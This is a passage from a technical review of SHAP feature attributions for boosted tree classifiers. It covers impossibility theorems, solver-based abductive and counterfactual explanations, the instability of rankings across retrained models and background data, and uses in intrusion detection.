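The critics also claim more than their proofs show. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) predicts that using Shapley values in high-risk domains will "inevitably" lead people to overlook important features. A constructed function shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in trained models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how such functions are distributed.

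Relevance also depends on what counts as the same output. Suppose the small tree's outputs are margins and a service reviews every case with a margin above 0.25. When both features are on, both are now relevant, because either one guarantees a review. Even if only feature 2 is known to be on, the margin is 1 or 1.5. If the service raises its threshold to 1.25, it no longer reviews the case, and only feature 1 guarantees that outcome. Feature 2 is irrelevant again, although neither the model nor the SHAP values of the margin have changed. An explanation of the decision therefore has to take the threshold into account, which SHAP values of the margin don't do.

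### What a positive value suggests

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which a SHAP value suggests the wrong change to a feature. A model has one feature x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². For a person with x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. The person's x is above average and its SHAP value is positive, which suggests that a higher x would improve the score further. But x = 1 already gives the highest possible score, and raising x to 2 would lower the score to 1.

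When a model has several features, a feature's SHAP value need not match the effect of any change the person could make, even if the person is compared with someone who got the desired outcome. The Shapley formula averages the feature's marginal contributions, and the effect of changing only that input to the other person's value is just one of them.

Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom (the linearity axiom in Sobolev's list), which makes the formula unique but has little intuitive appeal when the model isn't additive. Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. The expected output is 0 unless every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share of the final output. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though one input is a hundred times larger than the other. The equal split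 is defensible because knowing either input alone leaves the expected output at 0. But it doesn't show how the output responds to a change. Adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

One of the objections from Kumar and colleagues seems weaker. In their example, beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, which is necessary, and Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with dividing the credit among the conditions. Suppose each of the three conditions holds half the time, independently of the others. For a beetle with all three, the SHAP values are about 0.46 for temperature and 0.08 for each mutation. Temperature ranks first, as people prefer, although a reader couldn't tell from the values alone that it was necessary.

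### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures are not limited to odd examples. They consider an analyst who sees only the attributions and wants to choose between two descriptions of the model near a case, for instance that the score rises or that it falls as the payment amount increases.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output, which is the property called local accuracy in SHAP. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but do not prove it.

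They also assume that the background data include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true, and that the family of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

The proof relies on being free to change the model's behavior on inputs away from the one being explained. To illustrate with a small tree, suppose payment amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, the amount is the only feature, and we want to explain a payment of 50 dollars.

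| Amount | Margin, model A | Margin, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 to 45 | 0 | 2 |
| 45 to 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 55 to 65 | 2 | 0 |
| Over 65 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have an average margin of 0.3 and a margin of 1 at 50 dollars, so the amount gets a SHAP value of 0.7 in both. If the payment rises to 60 dollars, the margin rises to 2 in model A and falls to 0 in model B. We can also give the amount any SHAP value without changing how either model behaves between 35 and 65 dollars. If we change the margin for payments under 35 and over 65 dollars from 0 to 1, the SHAP value becomes 0, and if we change it to 2, the SHAP value becomes −0.7.

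An analyst who knows only the SHAP value must treat both models alike. By the theorem, if a rule guesses the direction from the attributions, its success rates on the rising model where it does worst and the falling model where it does worst add up to at most 100 percent. Tossing a coin also achieves 100 percent, and in this sense the rule is "no better than random guessing". This result concerns the worst cases in a whole family of models, so it does not mean that SHAP values point in the wrong direction half the time in practice.

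The same limit applies to judging whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

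To find out whether trained models behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 cases per network. They varied one feature by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction or size of the change in the model's output. SHAP was close to chance in almost all the experiments. On the five tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's output very near a case sometimes did much better. One of these is the gradient, the slope of the output at the case, but it doesn't help with boosted trees because their output consists of flat steps, where the slope is zero almost everywhere.

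### How far the theorem reaches tree ensembles

Tree ensembles cannot produce sloping lines, so they don't meet the second assumption as stated, but the payment example shows that the construction also works with steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines trees directly.

Suppose the recipient already knows the type of model and its output for one case. An explanation is informative here if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that this knowledge left possible. For trees of unlimited depth and continuous features, interventional SHAP values never rule out any such pattern. The values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can therefore match the SHAP values and still produce any predictions on a finite dataset,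 by using tiny leaves that avoid those inputs.

The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, for which Bordt and von Luxburg proved that SHAP values recover each feature's curve exactly. Each SHAP value gives the curve's height only for the case being explained, and because the curve can jump anywhere, it may take any other value at a slightly different input. For trees of unlimited depth, any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative, so auditors risk error when they infer a model's general behaviour from thousands of them.

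SHAP values become informative if the trees have a known maximum depth, but the theorem that shows this concerns a single tree. Combining a boosted classifier's 500 trees of depth six into one could produce a tree of depth 3,000. The proof relies on a sample with more cases than the tree can have leaves, and a tree of that depth can have 2^3000 leaves, far more than the number of cases any database could hold. The theorem also doesn't show how much an informative explanation reveals. It therefore gives little practical assurance for a realistic ensemble.

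These are again worst-case results. A boosted classifier trained on real payments is unlikely to have contrary behaviour in tiny leaves, and its SHAP values may often point in the right direction. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm, but they object to relying on them in high-stakes uses without further information about the model. The experiments with neural networks give only indirect evidence of how often SHAP values for boosted trees mislead.

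### Changing one feature and looking

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent sensitivity, whether a smooth model responds to small changes in ten features.

Boosted trees are easier to test one feature at a time because, with the other features held at the case's values, the margin can change only at the thresholds the trees use for that feature. A program can list these thresholds and run the model once in each interval between them, which gives the complete curve without sampling error. The ensemble of 500 trees of depth six has at most 31,500 thresholds, or about 1,050 per feature if the 30 features share them equally. The whole curve for one feature would then take about three million steps, less than three times the count for the original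 TreeSHAP algorithm.

For the payment of 50 dollars, this curve would distinguish model A from model B. It would also give the answer to the locked-out customer's question about the old phone, although a single run of the model is enough for that. The method becomes impractical when many features can change together. Two features with 1,050 thresholds each have 1.1 million combinations of intervals, and ten have about 10^30.

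### Finding sufficient sets with a solver

To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with every feature fixed at the case's value. It then frees the features one at a time, each time checking whether any input that matches the case on the features still fixed would get a different decision. If no such input exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. After one check per feature, the features that are still fixed form an abductive explanation.

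The result can depend on the order in which features are freed. The beetle with both mutations has two correct explanations. Freeing the first mutation first leaves temperature and the second mutation, while starting with the second mutation leaves temperature and the first.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that, if allowed to change, can alter the decision. The beetle has two such sets, one with temperature alone and one with both mutations. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and Létoffé and colleagues describe how a program can use this to find all explanations of one kind from those of the other. With a review threshold of 0.25, the two login models have different contrastive explanations despite their equal SHAP values. The login model has two, the device alone and the country alone, while the additive model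 has only one, the device and country together.

Each check is easy for a single tree but hard in general for an ensemble, because the trees can combine in many ways. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that Ignatiev and colleagues did this check for boosted trees in 2022 using MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver looks for true-or-false values that meet every strict condition and maximise a weighted total. Here the conditions ensure that every tree sends the same input to exactly one leaf, and the weights represent the leaf values. If the highest total for the opposite decision does not reach the threshold, the fixed features guarantee the original decision.

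This guarantee covers more than one case, because a tree ensemble does not distinguish between values that lie between the same two neighbouring thresholds. Fixing an amount at 50 dollars may therefore be equivalent to fixing it anywhere between 48 and 53. The explanation is then a rule that holds for every input within those limits. The better-known anchors method also produces such rules, but it searches heuristically and usually allows some exceptions. An anchor without exceptions is informative, but Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with any exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions could be anywhere.

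The rule may still be too long for an analyst to use. The procedure guarantees that no feature in the set is superfluous, but with 30 features the set could still contain 25. Finding the smallest set requires a harder search. The rule must also hold for impossible inputs, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history, which can add features to the set that would be unnecessary if the rule only had to cover real cases.

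### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics have also proposed a way to keep Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues change the payoff to

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise

Shapley and Martin Shubik used this kind of game, in which a coalition either wins or loses, to measure voting power in 1954. In the small tree, feature 1 wins alone and feature 2 adds nothing, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For the beetle, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which is the same ranking as with ordinary SHAP values.

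The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show which features counted against the decision, and they no longer add up to the margin. They also don't show whether the customer could have avoided the alert by using a known device. For a login from a new device in a new country, each feature scores 1/2 whether an alert requires both features or only one. Using a known device would prevent the alert only if both are required.

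No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the corrected scores, so the critics' program, nuSHAP, samples orders of the features. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a finite set of inputs, so an input outside the set could be a counterexample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the shap package on 50 cases from each of three datasets, using XGBoost models.

| Dataset | nuSHAP, seconds per case | shap sampling method, seconds per case |
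|---|---|---|
| clean1 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| coil0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| dna | 4.5 | 23.0 |

The comparison favors nuSHAP because the shap package was running its general sampling method rather than TreeSHAP, which takes around a millisecond per case. The two programs ranked features very differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, with most weight on the top three features, the average agreement for these models was between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the ranking ignored the sign of the SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues regard this as evidence against SHAP. It does show that the choice of payoff matters in trained models, but one would expect low agreement between two measures of different things.

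### Searching for the nearest different decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "the service would have accepted this payment at 40 dollars". The aim is usually to find the smallest such change, measured by a distance that reflects how hard each feature is to alter. When the explanation is meant to help the person get a better outcome, researchers call it recourse.

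Vidal and Ferry describe an exact method for tree ensembles, called OCEAN, that Parmentier and Vidal published in 2021. It turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

- In each tree, one unit of flow enters at the root and must reach a single leaf. A yes-or-no variable at each level decides whether it goes left or right.
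- Further constraints tie these turns to the feature values, so that all the trees receive the same input.
- The leaf values must add up to the desired decision.
- The solver then looks for the input that meets all these conditions at the lowest cost.

For 500 trees of depth six, this means 3,000 yes-or-no variables and up to 63,500 flow variables. Solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers of this type have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. In a 2026 comparison by Khouna and colleagues, constraint programming was the most versatile approach. MaxSAT did best for ensembles in which each tree casts one vote, unlike boosted trees, which add up scores. A second method by Khouna and colleagues does most of its computation in advance by building a map of the model's decision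 regions. It then finds an optimal counterfactual within milliseconds, which would be fast enough for a customer to try different options on a website.

Günther and colleagues show that, for trees of unlimited depth, a counterfactual is uninformative without proof that no smaller change would alter the decision. If we know only that the service accepts 40 dollars, we can't infer whether it accepts 39. If 40 dollars is provably the nearest accepted amount to 50, we also know that the service would reject everything between 40 and 60. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs rely on heuristic search and so cannot give this guarantee. However, the exact methods for tree ensembles can give it.

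A counterfactual proven to require the smallest change usually lies just across a threshold, so a small additional change or a retrained model may reverse the decision again. Which change is smallest depends on the weight someone assigned to changes in each feature. The search should exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and inputs that never occur. OCEAN can enforce both conditions, but the proof then covers only the inputs the search allowed.

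### Claims that need a direct test

SHAP values support statements such as "the payment amount accounts for 0.7 of the difference between this score and the average". The claims below are about how the model would behave, and each can be tested more directly on a boosted classifier.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model never uses this feature | Search the trees for a split on it. If there is none, the claim is true. |
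| A higher amount would raise the score | Run the model once in each interval between the thresholds for the amount. |
| The old phone would have avoided the lock | Run the model once with that change. |
| These three features were enough for the alert | Ask a solver for an input that shares them but gets a different decision. |
| No smaller change would have led to approval | Run an exact counterfactual search with stated costs and limits. |

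The first three tests need no special software, so teams have little excuse for inferring the answers from a SHAP chart. The solver-based tests are more demanding, and a team may reasonably reserve them for disputed decisions or cases where the law requires reasons. All of these tests examine how the model responds to an altered input. A lender can establish that its classifier would have approved an applicant if their income had been higher, but rerunning the model cannot show whether a higher income would make that applicant more likely to repay.

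## How stable the explanations are

SHAP values and the direct tests both describe a single trained classifier. If a fraud team retrains its classifier, the scores can stay almost the same while a different feature moves to the top of the SHAP chart. Two analysts who explain the same login with the same model can also get different explanations. These differences have four possible sources, and exact TreeSHAP is guaranteed to remove only one.

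| What differs between two explanations | Does exact TreeSHAP remove the variation? |
|---|---|
| The trained model, because of a new seed, new settings or new data | No |
| The type of model, such as a linear model instead of boosted trees | No |
| The background rows | Only in the path-dependent variant, which uses none |
| The coalitions an estimator happens to sample | Yes, because it samples none |

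In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got identical values. With Kernel SHAP, the variance between runs was 0.007. The variance between different models was 0.145, about 20 times as large.

### How boosting picks a favourite

When two features are strongly correlated, splitting on either one improves a tree almost equally, so tiny differences decide which one it uses. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that boosting amplifies this arbitrary choice. The first tree removes part of the shared signal from the errors, and splitting on the same feature again reduces the remaining errors slightly more than splitting on the other. Later trees therefore keep using that feature, and it ends up with most of the SHAP credit.

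Their simplest illustration replaces trees with straight lines. Let the outcome be A plus noise, and let B be a second feature with correlation ρ to A, both with variance 1. If the first step fits A with learning rate η, the remaining error is (1 − η)A plus noise. The gain from a second step is then

(1 − η)² for A, and ρ²(1 − η)² for B

At a correlation of 0.9, A's gain is 1.23 times B's, so boosting picks A again.

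But A is the better feature in this example, so the preference for it isn't arbitrary. The result reverses if the outcome is (A + B)/2 plus noise. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the error left after a step on A has a covariance of 0.855 with A and 0.8645 with B. The next step therefore picks B, and the steps alternate between the two features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the favouritism in real ensembles to things the linear version lacks, such as threshold splits, deeper trees and random limits on which columns a tree can use.

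The evidence for first-mover bias is experimental. In groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, the top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily as a single XGBoost model gained trees. When the researchers divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat.

It is less clear how strong the favouritism becomes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive that the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as another feature in its group, which is 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. In XGBoost they measured ratios of 1.3 for trees of depth three and 1.9 for depth six. Those models used a learning rate of 1, far above the usual values, so even these ratios may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

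### Stability across retrained models

To see what this does to feature rankings, Caraker and colleagues generated datasets of 5,000 rows and 50 features, in ten groups of five. The outcome was a number that depended equally on all features within a group. They compared the usual practice, explaining the best of 30 tuned XGBoost models, with a method they call DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):

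- Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, and let each tree use only 10 to 50 percent of the features.
- Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
- Select up to 30 of these that rely on different features (about 12 in practice).
- Compute interventional SHAP values for each selected model, with 100 background rows, and average them.

They repeated each method R = 50 times and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Stability is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two runs:

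Stability = 2/(R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ_S(r, s)

where the sum covers all 1,225 pairs of runs r and s. If a feature's ranks in the two runs differ by d, then ρ_S = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) for n features. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

The comparison also included an average over 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, and a single model with about 15,000 trees, roughly as many as the 200 DASH models combined.

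| Data | Single tuned model | One very large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, correlation 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Synthetic, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Californian house prices | 0.969 | | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Plain averaging over seeds did as well as DASH on the synthetic data, which suggests that the models' independence matters more than how they are selected. The very large model's instability is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than it looks. That model predicted worse than the tuned model, and its stability was already 0.017 lower when the features were uncorrelated and there was no shared signal to capture. The gap grew only to 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9.

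The synthetic scores all look high because Spearman correlation over 50 features barely changes when the top features change order. Swapping the first two features lowers it from 1 to 0.9999, and even reversing the order within all ten groups would leave it at 0.981. The overlap between the top five features of different runs shows the differences between methods more clearly. At a feature correlation of 0.9, it was 0.86 for DASH, about 0.55 for the single tuned model and 0.43 for the very large one.

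The breast cancer data show a much larger difference. They contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of measurements, including those among radius, perimeter and area, have correlations above 0.9. The data split stayed the same in all 50 runs, so the stability score of 0.376 reflects only the choice of model. However, each run searched for the best settings again, so the score doesn't measure stability when a team retrains with fixed settings and a new seed. Searching 200 configurations instead of 30 lowered the score further, to 0.339.

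Averaging helps less when the data change. In another experiment at a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues combined seven data samples with seven model seeds. For the single tuned model, the choice of model accounted for 41 percent of the variation in importance and the data sample for 38 percent. DASH reduced the variation due to the model by 86 percent, but the variation due to the data by only 31 percent. A fraud team that retrains on new payments every month can therefore expect its importance ranking to change even if it averages.

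Which type of model looks more stable can depend on the measure. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of retrained models with 47 features. Over the full ranking, a linear model had a Spearman correlation of 0.917, while boosted trees and random forests averaged 0.76 to 0.79 because their many unimportant features changed places. The study also compared the top five features, which would matter more to an analyst who reads only the top of the chart. For this it used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Boosted trees scored 0.80, random forests 0.76 and a neural network 0.38. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so the boosted models typically agreed on four or five.

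### The same model with different background rows

Two SHAP charts can disagree even if nobody retrains the model. In the original login model, a new device and a new country each get 0.75. Suppose an analyst computes interventional values from 100 randomly drawn logins, of which 47 have a new device, 53 a new country and 25 both. The device then gets 0.81 and the country 0.69. If the device and country counts are reversed, the two values swap. Both samples are ordinary and the values differ only slightly between them, but the top feature changes.

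In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term explanation multiplicity for situations like this, in which several valid SHAP explanations of the same case differ substantially. They used one random seed for training the model and another for drawing the background rows, so varying one while holding the other fixed shows roughly how much disagreement comes from each. They used two small datasets, on German loan applicants and on diabetes, and two with about 45,000 rows each, on American incomes and on borrowers in financial distress. Each explanation used 100 background rows, and they compared all pairs among five runs.

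Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the small datasets, and redrawing the background caused more on the large ones. The disagreement from redrawing the background looked more serious by some measures than by others. Hwang and colleagues first compared the Euclidean distance between two sets of SHAP values with the distance expected if credit were allocated at random. The share of comparisons above this baseline rounded to zero for every dataset and model. But for a transformer network, the top three features changed in 24 to 49 percent of the same comparisons, depending on the dataset. On the borrower data, even the top feature differed in 43 percent, and confident predictions were also affected.

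These percentages do not apply directly to TreeSHAP. Hwang and colleagues used two sampling estimators, Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, for every model, including XGBoost, and explained probabilities instead of margins. But three of their datasets have at most ten features, few enough for Kernel SHAP to evaluate every coalition. On those datasets, the differences between Kernel SHAP runs on a fixed model should come from the background rows. Interventional TreeSHAP has the same weakness if the background rows are redrawn for each run.

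Using more rows makes the explanations more stable. On the borrower data, going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons in which the transformer's top three changed from 49 to 19 percent. Summarising the training data by 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree much more often, but the result was often far from the explanation based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three differed from the full-data top three in 89 percent of comparisons with cluster centres, but only 6 percent with random rows. Fixing the random seed also makes the values repeatable, but they still depend on 100 arbitrary rows.

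### Equally good models that disagree

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Caraker and colleagues trace the later work on explanations to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who in 2019 formalised the Rashomon set, meaning all models with close to the best performance, and showed that a feature's importance can vary widely within it. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues proposed using partial orders, which leave some features unranked relative to each other, to find consensus among such models.

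Thackshanaramana compared explanations across different model families, using 24 datasets and five types of model: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, random forests and logistic regression. The comparison used only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, and it produced 93,510 pairs of explanations. The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear one. Correlations between the three boosting libraries ranged from 0.71 to 0.73.

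On data from COMPAS, a reoffending risk score, XGBoost and logistic regression labelled some of the same defendants high-risk for different main reasons. For these defendants, prior convictions contributed most to XGBoost's predictions, while age contributed most to logistic regression's. The main reason given to a court could therefore depend on which model the developer chose.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which contribute to a tree model's SHAP values but which a linear model cannot represent. This is plausible, but the accompanying theorem, that the gap disappears when the true relationship has no interactions, is too strong. For example, a risk that is high for both very small and very large payments involves no interaction, but a linear model still can't fit it as a tree model can.

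The models also differed in accuracy, which averaged 82.7 percent for XGBoost and 79.2 percent for logistic regression. They predicted the same class, but their probabilities could differ. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the linear model, which may have added some disagreement between the explanations.

Thackshanaramana also retrained XGBoost on the same data with new seeds, found perfect agreement, and concluded that training variance explains none of the gap. But the models used default settings, under which XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns, so changing the seed probably had no effect. The result does not contradict the instability that Caraker and colleagues found when settings varied.

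The study also offers a way to check individual cases by averaging the agreement between all pairs of models that predict the same class. When this average was above 0.7, an additional model agreed with the explanation 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so a team would need to recalibrate them on its own data.

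### Does an average explain the model that decided?

*The Attribution Impossibility* shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when retraining yields good models that rank the features differently. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking faithful if it matches the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. If one good model ranks the device above the country and another ranks the country above the device, a fixed ranking without ties must contradict one of them.

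If two features are truly interchangeable, their order in the SHAP ranking will differ between two retrained models half the time. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Good models also often disagree in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

Averaging resolves the conflict by allowing ties. To decide whether two features are tied, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference in their importance by its standard error:

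Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation / √M)

where M is the number of models. Suppose that, over 25 models, the device exceeds the country by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Z is then 1, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so a report should treat the two as tied. If the true difference is 0.05, it takes about 68 models to reduce the chance of ranking them the wrong way round to 5 percent. If the true difference is zero, no number of models will produce a meaningful order.

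The objection to averaging SHAP values across models is that only one model locked the customer's account. In the earlier case, new devices and new countries always occur together. Suppose the deployed model adds 2 to the margin for a new device and ignores the country, while an equally accurate alternative adds 2 for a new country and ignores the device. For a login with both, the SHAP values for device and country are 1 and 0 in the deployed model and 0 and 1 in the alternative, so the average is 0.5 each. A customer shown these averages would think the country contributed to the lock, although the deployed model ignores it. Logging in from the same country with the old phone would lower the deployed model's margin to 0, but the average margin of the two models would still be 1.

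Averaging can also give credit to a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Caraker and colleagues tested this with two correlated features, only one of which influenced the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature received 6.8 percent of the credit from a single tuned model and 8.9 percent from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, it received 17.3 percent from DASH.

Caraker and colleagues compare the additional models to a stress test and don't propose replacing the deployed model's explanation. They recommend recording the deployed model's ranking next to the average and reporting unstable features as a group. This seems the right way for an auditor to use averaging, because it shows which parts of a ranking depend on an arbitrary choice during training. The person affected by a decision should still get an explanation of the model that made it, since that model's exact SHAP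 values are not wrong merely because another model would have had different ones.

Another approach is to combine the models first and then explain the combined model. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue for this when the aim is to learn which features matter in the world. They study global measures based on prediction error, such as how much the error rises without a feature. Averaging these scores over several models reduces random variation, but each score still reflects its own model's errors. Averaging the predictions first gives a model with lower expected error, and its importance scores are then usually closer to the truth.

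*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that, because of Shapley's linearity axiom, averaging several models' SHAP values for a single prediction gives exactly the SHAP values of their averaged output. This holds if all the explanations use the same background data, the ensemble averages margins rather than probabilities, and the SHAP values keep their signs when averaged. Averaging mean absolute values, as *The Attribution Impossibility* does for its rankings, generally doesn't give the importance scores of the averaged model.

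Caraker and colleagues report that explaining a single ensemble did not solve the instability problem, with a stability of 0.956 at a correlation of 0.9. But their ensemble was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, whereas Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging separately trained models.

If the service also makes its decisions with the averaged model, the averaged explanation describes the model that decided. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which trains models on random resamples of the data and averages them, can also make predictions stable across seeds. With 25 boosted models, scoring and explaining a login takes about 25 times as much computation, which is still feasible. The larger drawback is that the averaged model is a new classifier, so the team has to validate its error rates and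 choose its alert threshold again.

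## SHAP in intrusion, malware and fraud detection

Even when SHAP values are exact and stable, they describe the classifier that raised an alert, and a security analyst still has to work out what happened on the network. Most of the evidence here comes from intrusion detection, because researchers can share recorded traffic more easily than banks can share payments.

### One alert from the network to the screen

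Suppose an intruder inside an office network looks for open services by trying to connect to a server on port 3389, and the server refuses the connection. A monitoring program records the exchange as a flow (the packets that pass between two endpoints during one connection) and summarises it in numbers such as duration, packet count and mean packet length. CICIDS2017, a benchmark of traffic recorded over five days, has 78 such features.

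The classifier could be like the one in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026), an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth six. The flow passes through up to 600 tests and gets a margin of 2, a probability of 88 percent. The SHAP values might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Contribution | Log-odds |
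|---|---|
| Base value | −4.0 |
| Flow duration | +2.2 |
| Destination port | +1.8 |
| Packets sent by the intruder's machine | +1.3 |
| Mean length of those packets | +1.1 |
| The other 74 features together | −0.4 |
| Margin | 2.0 |

The analyst's screen probably shows "attack, 88%" and the four largest bars. Every step on the way there has discarded something.

| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
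| Packets to flow | The content and order of the packets, and the machine's other connections |
| Flow to feature vector | Addresses and times, if developers remove them, and extreme values that they clip |
| Feature vector to margin | The type of attack, if the classifier has only two classes |
| Margin to SHAP values | The thresholds, and which features acted in combination |
| SHAP values to screen | The base value, the smaller contributions and the choice of background data |

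One refused connection is ordinary, but a port scan is suspicious because the same machine has tried hundreds of ports. A classifier can use this only if someone adds a feature that counts them. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system with such counts, and in confirmed scans the numbers of distinct ports and hosts dominated the SHAP values.

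The second step can also make a bar refer to a value that the flow never had. If a flow's recorded duration is zero, its packet rate is infinite. The pipeline in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) replaces infinite values with the median of the training data. The SHAP value for "packets per second" then gives the effect of a typical rate, even though the flow was very unusual.

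The analyst has to turn the SHAP bars into a statement about the event, and can easily add claims that the model's output doesn't support. Vela and Pellicer offer a sample sentence for a forensic report, in which large transfers, persistent connections and asymmetric packet sizes are "consistent with exfiltrating behavior". Their classifier only separates attacks from benign traffic, so its SHAP values can't show that an attack is data theft rather than, say, a flood of requests. The feature they cite for asymmetric packet sizes is a packet count. They also interpret flow duration as a sign of persistent connections in port scans, although they describe the flows in a scan as extremely short. A positive bar for duration could come from a long flow or a short one, so the screen should at least show the feature's value and usual range next to the bar.

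### What recent studies displayed and what they tested

*Detecting Cybersecurity Threats by Integrating Explainable AI with SHAP Interpretability* (Srisumrith and Sodsee, 2026) also used CICIDS2017. *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, 2026) used about 120,000 records of drone-network traffic, each labelled as normal or as one of four attacks. The table compares these studies with the two above. The F1 score combines the share of alerts that are real attacks with the share of attacks that raise an alert.

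| Study | Model and data | Score | Top features | Check on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela and Pellicer | XGBoost, CICIDS2017 | F1 0.97 | Duration, byte and packet rates, packet count and length, destination port | Compared real with synthetic attacks |
| Srisumrith and Sodsee | XGBoost, CICIDS2017 | Accuracy 99.92% | Byte and packet rates, in a random forest | Compared with another importance measure on a different model |
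| Zarkadis and Douligeris | XGBoost, UAVIDS-2025 | F1 0.95 | Packet drop rate, received bytes and byte rate, port 654 | Examined individual errors |
| Bouke and colleagues | LightGBM, CICIDS2017 | F1 0.999 | Variety of TCP flags | Compared rankings between training runs |

Bouke and colleagues also trained CatBoost, which detected 99.9 percent of the attacks in CICIDS2017, slightly more than LightGBM. However, they report SHAP results only for LightGBM.

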